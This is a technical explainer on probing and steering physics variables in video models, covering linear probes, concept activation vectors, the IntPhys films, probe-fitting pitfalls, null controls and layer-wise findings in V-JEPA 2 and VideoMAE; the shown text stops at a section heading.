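# Reading and writing physics in video models: linear probes, concept activation vectors and steering

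## Video models, intuitive physics and the difference between reading and writing

A video model is a neural network trained on a large number of video clips. Some video models turn a clip into numbers that other programs can use; others produce new clips. Although nobody gives these networks the laws of motion, researchers who record a network's internal numbers during a clip of a rolling ball can often work out from them the ball's speed and direction, and whether the scene breaks a basic rule of physics. They usually do this with a linear probe, a very simple statistical model fitted to the internal numbers. The fitted probe also defines a direction in the space of those numbers. In steering, an experimenter pushes the numbers along that direction while the network runs, hoping to change what it predicts or generates. Reading means getting a physical quantity out of a network. Writing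 means setting that quantity to a new value so that the network's output changes accordingly, which may fail even when reading succeeds.

### From pixels to hidden states

The models in question are transformers, the type of network that also underlies chatbots. A transformer takes in a list of vectors, its tokens, so the first job is to cut a clip into pieces. Tong, Song and colleagues (2022), in *VideoMAE*, used small cubes two frames deep and 16 by 16 pixels across. A clip of T frames, each H pixels high and W pixels wide, then yields

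T/2 × H/16 × W/16

tokens. Sixteen frames of 224 by 224 pixels give 8 × 14 × 14 = 1,568 of them. Each cube holds 1,536 colour values (2 × 16 × 16 pixels in three colours), and a learned linear map turns these into a vector of fixed length, 768 numbers in the base-size VideoMAE. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, chose the same cube size for the model of that name, which comes from Meta.

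The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the base-size VideoMAE. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, brings information into each token from other tokens, including those that cover other moments of the clip. Since a single cube spans only two frames, information about any longer motion has to be combined in this step. The second part is a small network that processes each token separately. Each part computes an update and adds it to the token's existing vector. This running sum, carried from the first layer to the last, is the residual stream.

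Because each layer adds its output to the stream, that output stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. Researchers can therefore read the stream's vectors, called the model's hidden states, after any layer. They can also add a vector of their own, for example after layer 5, which is the same operation the layers perform.

Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, recorded the residual stream at every layer of several video models. For most measurements, they averaged the hidden states over all tokens, which gives one vector per layer for each clip. Averaging can lose information about where and when something happened, so they also ran probes that keep the patches separate.

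### Encoders and generators

A video encoder outputs hidden states. To train one, Tong and colleagues hid 90 to 95 percent of the cubes in each clip and had the network reconstruct the missing pixels from the rest. They masked the same positions in every frame because neighbouring frames look so alike that the network could otherwise copy a missing patch from the previous frame. The encoder processes only the visible cubes, and a smaller network, the decoder, predicts the missing pixels. Researchers usually discard the decoder after training. *VideoMAE V2* (2023) scales up this method, and Joseph and colleagues examined its largest model, among others.

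V-JEPA 2 also learns by filling in masked parts of a video, but it predicts representations instead of pixels. For each hidden part, a predictor network predicts the vector that a slowly updated copy of the encoder computes from the complete clip. The loss is the absolute difference between the two vectors. Assran and colleagues argue that training a model to predict pixels puts effort into details nobody could predict, such as the position of each leaf on a tree, whereas a representation can leave these out and keep the path of a moving object. They trained encoders of up to one billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video.

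A video generator starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a video remains. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a small one for their experiments in *A Chosen Future Can Still Be Rewritten*. A separate, frozen network compresses a 129-frame video into a grid of 33 × 16 × 16 cells, which the generator groups into 2,112 tokens. Of these, 1,088 represent the frames the model is given and 1,024 represent the frames it has to produce. The generator runs the tokens through its 30 transformer layers 20 times, and each pass brings the second group closer to a finished video. The frozen network then decompresses the result into pixels.

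A hidden state in a generator is therefore identified by both a layer and a denoising step. Joseph and colleagues gave this as their reason for working on encoders, where one pass through the layers is the whole computation. However, an encoder produces no video that could show the effect of an edit. Alam (2026) steered VideoMAE in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* and acknowledges that the method does not directly produce altered frames. With a generator, an experimenter can edit a hidden state and then measure how a ball moves in the generated video.

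### Intuitive physics and the IntPhys films

Intuitive physics is the set of everyday expectations people hold about solid objects, such as that a toy behind a cushion still exists, a cube does not turn into a cone, and a ball does not vanish from one place and appear in another. Infants cannot answer questions, so to study how early these expectations arise, Jean Piaget watched whether babies search for hidden objects. Babies under eight or nine months mostly do not, and Piaget concluded that they cannot represent an object they no longer see. Critics replied that these babies might represent the object but lack the motor skill to search for it.

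*The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) traces the method that got around this problem to a 1985 experiment by Baillargeon and colleagues. Infants of five and a half months watched a screen swing through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then placed a box in the screen's path. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, and stopped against it at 120 degrees. In the impossible event, it swung through the full 180 degrees as if the box had gone. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, even though they had already grown bored with the full swing. The difference disappeared when the box stood outside the screen's path. Baillargeon and colleagues inferred that the infants still represented the hidden box and expected it to stop the screen. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations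 in the human adult brain* notes that researchers still disagree about what causes the longer looking. Some credit infants with real expectations about objects, while others point to simpler features of the display.

*IntPhys 2019* (Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2018) applied the design to machines. It used films rendered with a game engine and asked a system to give each one a plausibility score, which should be lower when the film contains a violation. The simplest films about object permanence open on one or two objects. A screen rises, hides everything for a while, and drops again to show one or two objects, so there are four films, one for each combination of opening and ending. Of the two that open on one object, the possible film ends with that object alone, and the impossible film ends with a second object beside it, although nothing was seen entering.

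Within that pair, a system could tell the films apart by counting the objects at the end, so the benchmark uses sets of four. The other possible film begins and ends with two objects, and the other impossible film begins with two and ends with one. Across the set, the possible and impossible films consist of exactly the same frames, so a system can succeed only by connecting what came before the screen with what came after.

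Each of the benchmark's three blocks tests one principle, but later papers disagree on the blocks' names. Joseph and colleagues use the names from the benchmark's own paper. Alam calls the second block continuity and the third solidity, the rule that two objects cannot occupy the same space. Solidity is not among the three principles Riochet and colleagues list, but a successor benchmark, *IntPhys 2* (2025), tests it alongside permanence, immutability and continuity.

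| Block | Principle according to Riochet and colleagues | What a violation looks like | Label in Alam |
|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | Object permanence | An object pops into or out of existence | Object permanence |
| O2 | Shape constancy | An object changes its shape | Object continuity |
| O3 | Spatio-temporal continuity | An object jumps from one place to another | Object solidity |

Human viewers often misjudge these films. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) reports human error rates on object permanence of 18 percent when the violation happened in plain view and 30 percent when a screen hid it. On continuity the rates were 28 and 47 percent, the last of which is close to guessing. A film is labelled "impossible" because its designers built a violation into it, and a person watching may well miss that violation.

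Researchers have tested video models on these films in two ways. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, stayed close to the infant experiments. They had models predict what comes next and treated a large prediction error as the equivalent of an infant's long look. By this test, models that predict in a learned representation space, as V-JEPA does, showed an understanding of object permanence and shape consistency. Joseph and colleagues, and Alam, instead used the labels to fit a classifier on the hidden states. The classifier can succeed even if the violation doesn't affect the model's own predictions, so a good score here supports a weaker conclusion. Riochet and colleagues considered the prediction-error test limited too, because it does not measure how well a system can use its grasp of physics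 for anything else.

### Probes and concept activation vectors

The classifier in those experiments is a linear probe. A researcher runs labelled clips through the model without changing its weights and stores the hidden states from one layer. The researcher then fits one probe weight per coordinate, 768 of them in the base-size VideoMAE, so that the weighted sum is high for impossible clips and low for possible ones. For a quantity such as speed, the sum should match the number itself. The probe is judged by its score on clips that weren't used in the fitting. Researchers keep the probe this simple because a powerful classifier might compute the answer itself from simpler features, whereas a weighted sum can do little more than pick up what the layer already represents explicitly.

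The probe separates possible clips from impossible ones with a flat boundary in the space of hidden states. The probe's weights form a vector in the same space, perpendicular to the boundary.

The idea of treating such a vector as the model's direction for a human concept goes back to *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, where Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) named it the concept activation vector (CAV). Their networks classified still images. To get a vector for "striped", they collected photos of striped things and random photos, fitted a linear classifier to the network's activations for the two sets, and took the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. A few dozen example photos could be enough. They then computed whether a tiny step along the "striped" vector would raise the network's "zebra" score for each of a set of zebra photos, and reported the share for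 which it would.

They also warned that any set of images, including a random one, produces a vector. To guard against this, they refitted each vector many times, typically 500, against new random photos, and kept only concepts whose results differed reliably from an even split.

Kim and colleagues measured how the network's own zebra score responded to a concept, so their method tested whether the concept affected the output as well as whether it could be read. But they used a derivative, which gives the effect of a vanishingly small step and is a poor guide to the effect of a large one. Alam takes a large step in VideoMAE by scaling the weight vector of a plausibility probe to length one, multiplying it by a chosen strength, and adding the result to the hidden states.

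### Readable and writable

A good probe may make a poor control, just as a car's speedometer does. The needle shows the speed accurately, but pushing it from 50 to 80 by hand changes only the reading. The driver has to press the accelerator to change the speed.

A variable is readable if a probe can predict it from the hidden states of clips the probe was not trained on. It is writable if an edit to the hidden states can set its value in the model's output. That output is the video for a generator and a later prediction by the model for an encoder. The same probe's score at the point of the edit cannot show that a variable is writable, because adding the probe's direction to a hidden state changes that score by simple arithmetic.

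Engineers have long kept two such properties apart. In 1960 Rudolf Kalman, in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, whose own examples include a car with an accelerator as input and a speedometer as output, gave them exact form. A state of a system is controllable if some input signal can bring the system from that state to rest in finite time. Observability concerns the other direction, whether an engineer can reconstruct the variables that no instrument measures from those that instruments do measure. One of Kalman's examples shows how control can fail. Two identical units, with states x₁ and x₂, run side by side on a single input u:

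dx₁/dt = −x₁ + d₁u  and  dx₂/dt = −x₂ + d₂u.

The two input terms cancel in the combination y = d₂x₁ − d₁x₂, which leaves dy/dt = −y. An engineer with a gauge on each unit could read y at every moment, but no input would affect y. Kalman (1963) proved in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* that the relation between a linear system's inputs and outputs determines only the part of the system that is both observable and controllable.

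Wang and colleagues extend the parallel to video models, where the correct motion may remain detectable inside a generator after that motion has stopped controlling the video. The parallel is loose because Kalman's theorems cover linear systems with fixed inputs and outputs, while a transformer is not linear and an experimenter may read or edit it at any layer. In both settings, though, the two properties need separate evidence.

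Studies of other kinds of models also separate reading a variable from writing it. *Representation Without Control* (2026), a study of language models, warns that information a probe can read from the hidden states may have no causal link to the output. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) followed language models through training and found directions that probes could read long before edits along them had any effect. For models that control robots, *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) separates three grades of evidence. The first is that a probe predicts a variable well on data like its training data. This can still rest on coincidence. For example, if a red mug was the only target object in training, the probe may have learned only to locate the red mug. The second is that the probe keeps working, without refitting, when the experimenters change the scene. The third is steerability,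 where shifting the hidden state to encode a new value makes the robot act as it would if the scene had changed.

The terms "readable" and "writable" appear in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), which found that a language model's hidden states distinguish giving in to a user from agreeing on the facts, but that adding a vector to the residual stream could not shift one without the other. The paper limits this finding to residual stream edits because other work suggests that finer edits to single attention heads might succeed. Wang and colleagues similarly say that causal writability, their term for the ability of an internal edit to change motion in the finished video, depends on where the edit is made and how strong it is, so a failed edit shows only that this particular edit did not work at that place and strength.

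## Labelling videos and fitting a linear probe

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the linear classifier probe as a tool for comparing the layers of a network. A mistake at any step of fitting a probe to a video model, from labelling the clips to scoring the predictions, can produce a high score even if the model barely represents the labelled variable.

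### Choosing the variable and its label

For plausibility the label is 0 for a possible clip and 1 for an impossible one. For speed it is a number, such as metres per second. Direction is harder because angles wrap around. Two balls rolling at 359° and 1° move almost identically, yet their labels differ by 358, and a regression that settled halfway between them would predict 180°, the opposite direction. Joseph and colleagues therefore fitted probes with two outputs, the sine and the cosine of the angle. The two balls then get the labels (−0.02, 1.00) and (0.02, 1.00), which are close together. The predicted angle is

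θ̂ = atan2(predicted sine, predicted cosine),

where atan2 gives the angle of the point with those coordinates. Errors count the short way round the circle, so random guesses are off by 90° on average.

The label must also be something that can be determined from the video. A viewer cannot tell a heavy ball from a light one of the same size, so no probe could recover momentum from a clip in which mass varied freely. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) gave all their simulated balls the same density, so the visible radius determines the mass.

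A label computed by a formula can still be wrong. In *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, Ghorbani (2026) measured the downward acceleration of jumping bodies in models that generate human movement from text. The first rule for "airborne" was based only on the feet, so it also counted bodies that were crawling or hovering a few centimetres above the floor. Under that rule, the measured acceleration for one model's jumps was 3.75 m/s² in one run and 7.55 m/s² in another, far below the 9.81 m/s² of real gravity. After Ghorbani separated hovering from falling, the median for jump prompts was above 9 m/s². A probe fitted to the first set of labels would have learned mostly to detect hovering.

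### Choosing the videos

Filmed videos are closest to the models' training data, but nobody can measure an exact speed or force from them. Kneifl and colleagues therefore used a physics simulator, which stores the position and velocity of every object in every frame. Simulated videos are less realistic, and Joseph and colleagues concede that their rendered clips of a single ball may not show how a model represents physics in natural video.

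Existing benchmarks are another source, though their labels may need converting. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, used Minimal Video Pairs, a benchmark of very similar video pairs in which the same question has opposite answers for the two videos. They kept only the yes-or-no questions about plausibility, which left 4,943 pairs. They labelled each video by the meaning of its answer because the order of the "yes" and "no" options varied.

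Appearance should vary independently of the physics, whatever the source of the videos. If every fast ball in a dataset were red, a probe could predict speed from colour. In their rolling scenes, Kneifl and colleagues sampled the ball's colour, size, starting point, speed and heading separately for each video. Start positions matter as much as colours. If balls that roll right always start on the left, a probe could predict direction from the first frame alone.

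Some physical quantities are hard to distinguish with a probe because they vary together. In the collision scenes of Kneifl and colleagues, kinetic energy and the magnitude of momentum had a correlation of 0.85. A probe that predicts one will therefore predict the other fairly well, so we can't tell from its score which of them the model represents.

### Recording the hidden states and pooling them

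Researchers record every layer, or a spread of layers, because they don't know in advance where a variable becomes readable. With an encoder, they run the labelled clips through the model. The videos a generator makes have no labels, so researchers give it a labelled video instead. Kneifl and colleagues add noise to the video and run a single denoising pass. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) run the generator's sampling procedure backwards, from the video to noise, and record the states along the way.

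In the base-size VideoMAE, the 1,568 tokens of a 16-frame clip hold about 1.2 million numbers per layer. The usual way to shrink this is to average over all N tokens:

x = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N) / N.

Averaging over the tokens gives 768 numbers and does not require knowing where the object is. However, it weakens information about small objects. If a ball covers 1.5 percent of the tokens, whatever the model stores only in those tokens shrinks to 1.5 percent of its size in the average, while differences in the background remain.

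Kneifl and colleagues compared this average over all tokens with an average over only the object's tokens, those inside a disk 1.5 times the object's radius. In the generator Wan 2.1, averaging over the object's tokens raised the probe's score for the strength of gravity in a scene from 0.13 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean. For the total momentum of two colliding balls, the average over all tokens scored higher, at 0.82 against 0.74, which makes sense because total momentum is a property of the whole scene. Averaging over the object's tokens also requires knowing the object's position, which a simulator provides but which would have to be tracked in filmed video.

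When a quantity changes during the clip, as a thrown ball's speed does, averaging over time would obscure the change, so Kneifl and colleagues average over space only. Each time step becomes a separate training example, labelled with the quantity's mean value over the frames that step covers.

A researcher can also skip pooling and give every coordinate of every token its own weight. For the VideoMAE clip above, that means fitting 1.2 million weights, usually on a few hundred videos. Kneifl and colleagues got usable probes of this kind for rolling direction, but not for other properties. Joseph and colleagues fitted small probes to single patches, which shows where direction is readable in the frame. Punzo and colleagues used a nonlinear attentive probe, a small transformer that learns which tokens to combine.

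### Fitting and scoring the probe

Each clip is now a vector x with a label y. The researcher first standardises the vectors, subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that coordinates with large values do not dominate. For a number such as speed, the prediction is a weighted sum plus a constant, ŷ = w·x + b. Ridge regression picks the weights w and the constant b that minimise

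Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖².

The first term is the squared error over the training clips. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. Without the penalty, a probe with many weights will fit chance patterns in the training clips. Predicting an angle requires two such regressions, one for its sine and one for its cosine.

For plausibility, logistic regression turns the same kind of sum into a probability that the clip is impossible:

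p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)).

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a sum of 1.2 gives 0.77. The fit minimises the cross-entropy, −Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)], usually with a penalty on the weights. The cross-entropy grows quickly as the probability the probe gives to the correct label approaches 0.

The score for a number is

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where ȳ is the mean label of the test clips. Perfect predictions give 1 and always guessing the mean gives 0. A probe that does worse than the mean gets a negative R², with no lower limit.

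For a binary label, the simplest score is accuracy, the share of clips the probe classifies correctly. Matched films allow other scores. Esmati and colleagues reported both per-video accuracy, where the probe classifies one film at a time, and pairwise accuracy, where it picks the impossible film from a matched pair. The pairwise task is easier because whatever the two films share cancels out. Punzo and colleagues used a stricter score on IntPhys 2, counting a scene of four films as correct only if both possible films rank above both impossible ones. Random scores would achieve this one time in six. Their attentive probe on the generator LTX-Video classified 64 percent of the films correctly but ordered only 43 percent of the scenes correctly.

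### Splitting the data

The probe must be tested on videos it was not trained on, not just on new frames from the same videos. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so if frame 10 of a video were in the training set and frame 11 in the test set, the probe could succeed by recognising the video. Kneifl and colleagues assign whole videos to five groups, fit the probe on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been the test set. They use only the training groups to compute the means and standard deviations for standardising and to choose λ.

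Matched films also have to go in the same part of the data split. Otherwise a test film may have a nearly identical film with the opposite label in the training set, and the score will partly reflect how the probe handles such pairs. Punzo and colleagues kept all four films of each IntPhys 2 scene in the same part, with 151 scenes for training, 51 for choosing settings and 51 for the final test. For Minimal Video Pairs, they also checked that no video file or underlying event appeared in more than one part.

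A researcher may try dozens of layers and penalties, and the best score among them is partly luck. If the researcher uses the test clips to choose the settings, that luck inflates the reported result, so a separate set of clips is used for the choice.

### A small example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model's hidden states had only two coordinates, and that four training clips, after pooling and standardising, had these vectors and speeds:

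(1, 1) → 8,  (1, −1) → 6,  (−1, 1) → 4,  (−1, −1) → 2.

The constant b is the mean speed, 5. Without a penalty, the weights would be (2, 1), and the probe would fit all four clips exactly. With λ = 1, ridge regression shrinks the weights to (1.6, 0.8).

Now take a test clip with three tokens, (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0.5). Their average is (1, 0.5), and the predicted speed is 5 + 1.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 7.0. Two more test clips work the same way:

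| Test clip | Pooled vector | Predicted speed | True speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.5) | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.5) | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| C | (−1, −0.5) | 3.0 | 3.5 |

The squared errors add up to 0.66, and the true speeds' squared distances from their mean add up to 4.5, so R² = 1 − 0.66/4.5 = 0.85. The unpenalised weights fit the training clips perfectly but would have given an R² of only 0.50 here. Dividing the weights (1.6, 0.8) by their length, 1.79, gives the probe direction (0.89, 0.45).

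### Shuffled labels

Real probes have many more weights than this. The IntPhys development set contains 360 videos, while each hidden state in the small Wan model that Esmati and colleagues studied has 1,536 coordinates. With more coordinates than training clips, a linear probe can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if they are random. Only the score on held-out clips is informative, and it is noisy when there are few clips.

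A permutation null shows how noisy a probe's score is. The researcher repeatedly shuffles the labels among the videos and reruns the entire procedure, including the choice of λ. The resulting scores show what the method produces when the labels are unrelated to the videos. Kneifl and colleagues ran 50 shuffles and got a mean R² of −0.056, slightly below zero because a probe fitted to noise does a little worse than guessing the mean. Ghorbani ran 1,000 shuffles for one plausibility probe on the 360 IntPhys videos. The average pairwise accuracy was 49.9 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance, but one shuffle in twenty reached 56.7 percent or more. A score of 55 percent from that probe with the true labels would therefore be weak evidence that it does better than chance.

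The right way to shuffle labels depends on what else could explain the probe's score. If a label changes over time, its values within a clip resemble each other, so the clip's whole series of labels should be moved intact to another clip. *Refit the Probe* (2026), a study of sequence models, shuffled labels this way. Its control probes, trained on the shuffled labels, stayed within 0.2 percentage points of chance on a task where the real probes were almost perfect.

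Shuffling labels within groups can also test whether a probe relies only on a suspected shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted from a language model's hidden states whether it would reach the right answer. Success was more common at some positions in the text than at others, so a probe could have scored well from position alone. Shuffling the labels only among states at the same position kept that shortcut available to the control probes, and all 50 probes trained on the real labels still beat them. Similarly, a video researcher could test whether a speed probe relies only on backgrounds by shuffling the speed labels among clips with the same background.

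### Control tasks and the strength of the probe

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) explains that a high score from a powerful probe proves little, because a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that loses no information about the input.

Joseph and colleagues trained a complete V-JEPA 2 predictor from scratch on the output of each encoder layer and tested it on videos of physically possible and impossible events. It did well even on the first layer, where linear probes perform near chance. They think the predictor was probably learning the task itself.

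Hewitt and Liang developed a test for such cases in language models. Their real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The hidden states cannot contain these tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

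| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good when judged only on the real task. The control task shows that the large network could have memorised most of its answers, and that the linear probe also memorises quite a lot.

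A control task differs from a permutation null, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes control tasks simply as random labels. A permutation null shuffles labels freely among clips, so there is no rule to carry over to the test set and even a powerful probe scores at chance. Hewitt and Liang's control task gives each word a random tag and keeps that tag wherever the word appears. A probe can apply memorised tags to the test set, so its accuracy there measures how much it can memorise. A video version could give each ball colour a random label and keep it across all clips.

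Critics dispute what selectivity measures. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues (2020) object that the control task is nothing like language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same tag in the control task. The best possible model for the control task is therefore one that only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran the control task on an untrained language model and found that accuracy dropped substantially. Accuracy on the control task therefore depends on both the hidden states and the probe, which makes selectivity an unreliable way to rank probes across models or layers.

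The untrained network has the same architecture as the trained model but random weights. Its layers still pass on much of their input, so a probe may well pick up something simple from them, such as how much of the picture changes. The gap between the two networks' probe scores is therefore a better measure of what training added than the trained model's score alone.

Some researchers deliberately use stronger probes. On Minimal Video Pairs, Punzo and colleagues found that a linear probe on V-JEPA got both videos right in 47.5 percent of pairs, compared with 87.7 percent for a small neural network and 95.0 percent for the attentive probe. Chance is 25 percent. When they retrained the attentive probe with labels shuffled within each pair, its accuracy on single videos fell from 97 to 51 percent, so the original probe was using a real relation between the hidden states and the labels. This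 test doesn't show whether V-JEPA already represents plausibility in some nonlinear form or whether the probe inferred it from simpler information, such as where objects are at each moment. The linear score matters more for steering, because only a linear probe provides a single direction to push along.

### Probing the raw input

A probe can also succeed because the variable was already readable in the model's input. Fitting a second probe to the input and comparing the results tests for this. Esmati and colleagues fitted one to the compressed videos that enter their generators. It had chance accuracy for plausibility, so they concluded that the generators construct the plausibility signal themselves.

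But a linear probe on the input is a weak baseline for this label. Some IntPhys films open with one or two objects and end with one or two, and they are possible only if the number stays the same. A weighted sum of the pixels adds a contribution from the opening, a₁ or a₂, to a contribution from the ending, c₁ or c₂. The two possible films together score (a₁ + c₁) + (a₂ + c₂), and the two impossible films score (a₁ + c₂) + (a₂ + c₁). These totals are equal whatever the weights are, so no linear probe on the pixels can rank both possible films above both impossible ones. Compression changes the details, but we would expect a linear probe on the compressed videos to score at chance even if they contained all the necessary information.

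Ghorbani found that linear probes on the compressed IntPhys videos reached at most 54 percent pairwise accuracy. When Ghorbani replaced the values with the absolute size of their change from one frame to the next, a linear probe reached 78 percent. This calculation is fixed and involves no training, so the compressed videos already contained a good deal of the information the probe needed. Signed changes did not help. One likely reason is that an object popping into view and an object popping out of view produce changes of similar size but opposite sign.

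A layer computes its hidden states from the video, the prompt and random noise, so they cannot contain information about the label that these inputs lack. When a probe does better on a layer than on the input, the layer has made that information easier to extract. This is still a finding, but a fair comparison requires equally flexible and equally well-tuned probes on the layer and the input.

Ghorbani's main experiment shows how much the tuning matters. Ghorbani compared the layers of a text-to-motion model with the model's running estimate of the finished motion. For a measure of the body's balance, a linear probe on the best layer scored an R² of 0.84, against 0.78 for balance calculated directly from the estimate, so the layers seemed to contain more information about balance than the estimate did. But after Ghorbani tuned a flexible probe for each, the estimate scored higher, 0.89 to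 0.86. The amount of training data can also reverse such a comparison. With only 25 training prompts, the direct calculation beat every trained probe, since it had almost nothing to learn.

### Changing the scene

None of these checks rules out a shortcut present throughout the dataset, because the test clips contain it too. Altering the videos can expose such a shortcut. Punzo and colleagues repeated a single frame for the whole clip, which removes all motion, and separately played the frames in random order. On Minimal Video Pairs, both changes lowered scores sharply. On IntPhys 2, a single frame was again not enough, but for V-JEPA 2.1 the linear and attentive probes scored exactly the same with the frames in random order. Those two probes therefore did not rely on the order of events, even though the benchmark is meant to test whether objects persist over time.

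A more direct check is to test the fitted probe on scenes that look different. Joseph and colleagues trained direction probes on one half of the frame and tested them on the other. Kneifl and colleagues replaced a wooden floor with a checkerboard, a ball with a soda can, or an overhead view with a side view. Applied unchanged, their object-level probes had a median R² of only 0.16, but their predictions still had a median correlation of 0.90 with the true values. This suggests that much of the error came from predictions with the wrong scale or offset.

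They therefore fitted a scaling factor and a constant for each probe on ten videos of the new scene, leaving the probe's weights unchanged. The median R² then rose to 0.88 for Wan 2.1 and 0.91 for CogVideoX-1.5, but only to 0.30 for a third generator, Open-Sora 2.0. For the first two models, the probe direction found in one scene still worked well in another.

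## What probes read in video encoders

A physics engine, the software that moves objects in a video game, stores each object's position and velocity in separate slots. Joseph and colleagues (ICML, July 2026) fitted probes at every layer of two families of video encoders to find out whether the encoders do something similar or spread physical information over many coordinates.

The researchers probed three sizes of V-JEPA 2, with 24, 32 and 40 layers, and several sizes of VideoMAE-v2. They took plausibility labels from the IntPhys videos and rendered their own clips for motion.

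### The ball videos

Each clip shows a ball moving in a straight line across a plain floor, seen from directly above, for 16 frames (two thirds of a second). There are 392 clips, covering eight directions, seven speeds from 1 to 7 metres per second, and seven starting positions for each combination of direction and speed. There is no friction, so the ball moves at constant speed.

The starting positions are drawn at random from the same central square for every direction, so the first frame should not reveal the direction. Some direction tests lack this control. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) reports that linear probes on four frozen encoders identified motion direction with 95.7 to 98.8 percent accuracy, but the object's position in the first time step was enough to solve the task. SigLIP, which encodes still images, scored 97.4 percent.

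A second set of 280 clips covers acceleration, with the ball speeding up at 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 m/s². Because every ball starts from rest and every clip is the same length, the average speed is always the same fraction of the acceleration, about one third in these units. A probe that picks up only average speed would predict acceleration perfectly, so a good score for acceleration adds little to a good score for speed.

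### Plausibility, layer by layer

In the first layers of the larger models, probes for plausibility do little better than chance. About one third of the way through the network, accuracy climbs steeply to between 85 and 95 percent, depending on the model. It peaks near the middle and then declines towards the output. In the 24-layer V-JEPA 2, the climb occurs around layer 8. Joseph and colleagues named this stretch of layers the Physics Emergence Zone. Object permanence, shape constancy and continuity become readable at about the same depth.

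To see whether any label would produce a jump at one third of depth, the researchers tried other tasks on the same layers. They found a similar jump for detecting shuffled video frames, but none for counting objects, recognising everyday actions or classifying photographs. They concluded that the zone has to do with coherence over the whole clip, so "physics" may be too narrow a name for it. Shuffling a video of a street puts its frames in the wrong order but breaks no rule about solid objects that a viewer would need to know.

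The pattern does not hold for every encoder. The small VideoMAE-v2 models show no reliable transition. Alam found something similar in the 12-layer VideoMAE, where layer 5 was best for plausibility at 70.1 percent, but layers 0 and 1 already reached 69.8 and 69.4 percent, so there is hardly a distinct zone. In the 24-layer V-JEPA 2, however, Esmati and colleagues also saw plausibility emerge at intermediate depth, using their own probing protocol.

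The decline after the middle is less certain than the rise. Punzo and colleagues probed encoders at a quarter, half, three quarters and all of their depth. On IntPhys 2, a small neural network fitted to V-JEPA 2 ordered 16 percent of the scenes correctly at a quarter of the depth, the level expected from random scores, and 54 percent at three quarters. This is consistent with a rise somewhere after the first quarter. On Minimal Video Pairs, however, the same kind of network did best at the last layer, with 86 percent of pairs correct. Linear probes on V-JEPA 2 also did best at the last layer on both benchmarks. Four depths are too few to locate a sharp transition, but the results show that the best layer depends on the videos.

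Joseph and colleagues suspect that the last layers keep less information about individual objects because they are specialized for the training objective, which is to predict hidden representations. They trained predictors on each layer's output, and those trained on the middle layers did best, which is consistent with the decline they measured.

### Speed before direction

Speed and acceleration are readable from the earliest layers, whereas direction becomes readable only in the Physics Emergence Zone. One likely reason is that a probe could estimate speed from how many patches of the image the ball passes over. In two thirds of a second, the slowest ball covers 0.7 metres and the fastest 4.7, so the fastest passes over many more patches. To tell left from right, the network has to connect where the ball was with where it went.

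A probe on the average of all tokens can read direction moderately well even before the zone, because it can combine weak signals from many patches. The change is sharp only for probes on single patches, which in the 24-layer V-JEPA 2 are unreliable up to layer 7 and work well from layer 8. *Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents* tested a model of the same size on 400 synthetic clips, and its probes chose among eight directions with 96 percent accuracy at layer 4 and 100 percent by layer 7. The two results are compatible, because picking one of eight directions is easier than predicting an angle from a single patch. Together they suggest that information about direction is present well before layer 8 and changes form at that layer.

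In the early layers, evidence about the ball's direction sits in the patches the ball crosses, in a form specific to their location. A probe fitted to balls in one half of the frame therefore does poorly in the other half. From the zone onwards, the network has turned this local evidence into a signal that has the same form across the frame. A probe fitted to one half now works in the other too, and many individual patches carry enough information to give the direction on their own.

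Joseph and colleagues compare this to the primate visual system. Cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, respond to motion within a small window. Cells in a later area, MT, combine signals from many such windows and respond to the direction of motion across a larger part of the scene. The order of processing is similar, but that is not evidence that the two systems compute direction in the same way.

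The researchers also looked for the effect in CLEVRER, a set of rendered videos in which several objects move and collide. They fitted a separate probe for each kind of object. The scores rose at about the same depth as they had for a single ball, but R² stayed below 0.4, compared with 0.97 for the ball.

### Blocking nearby attention

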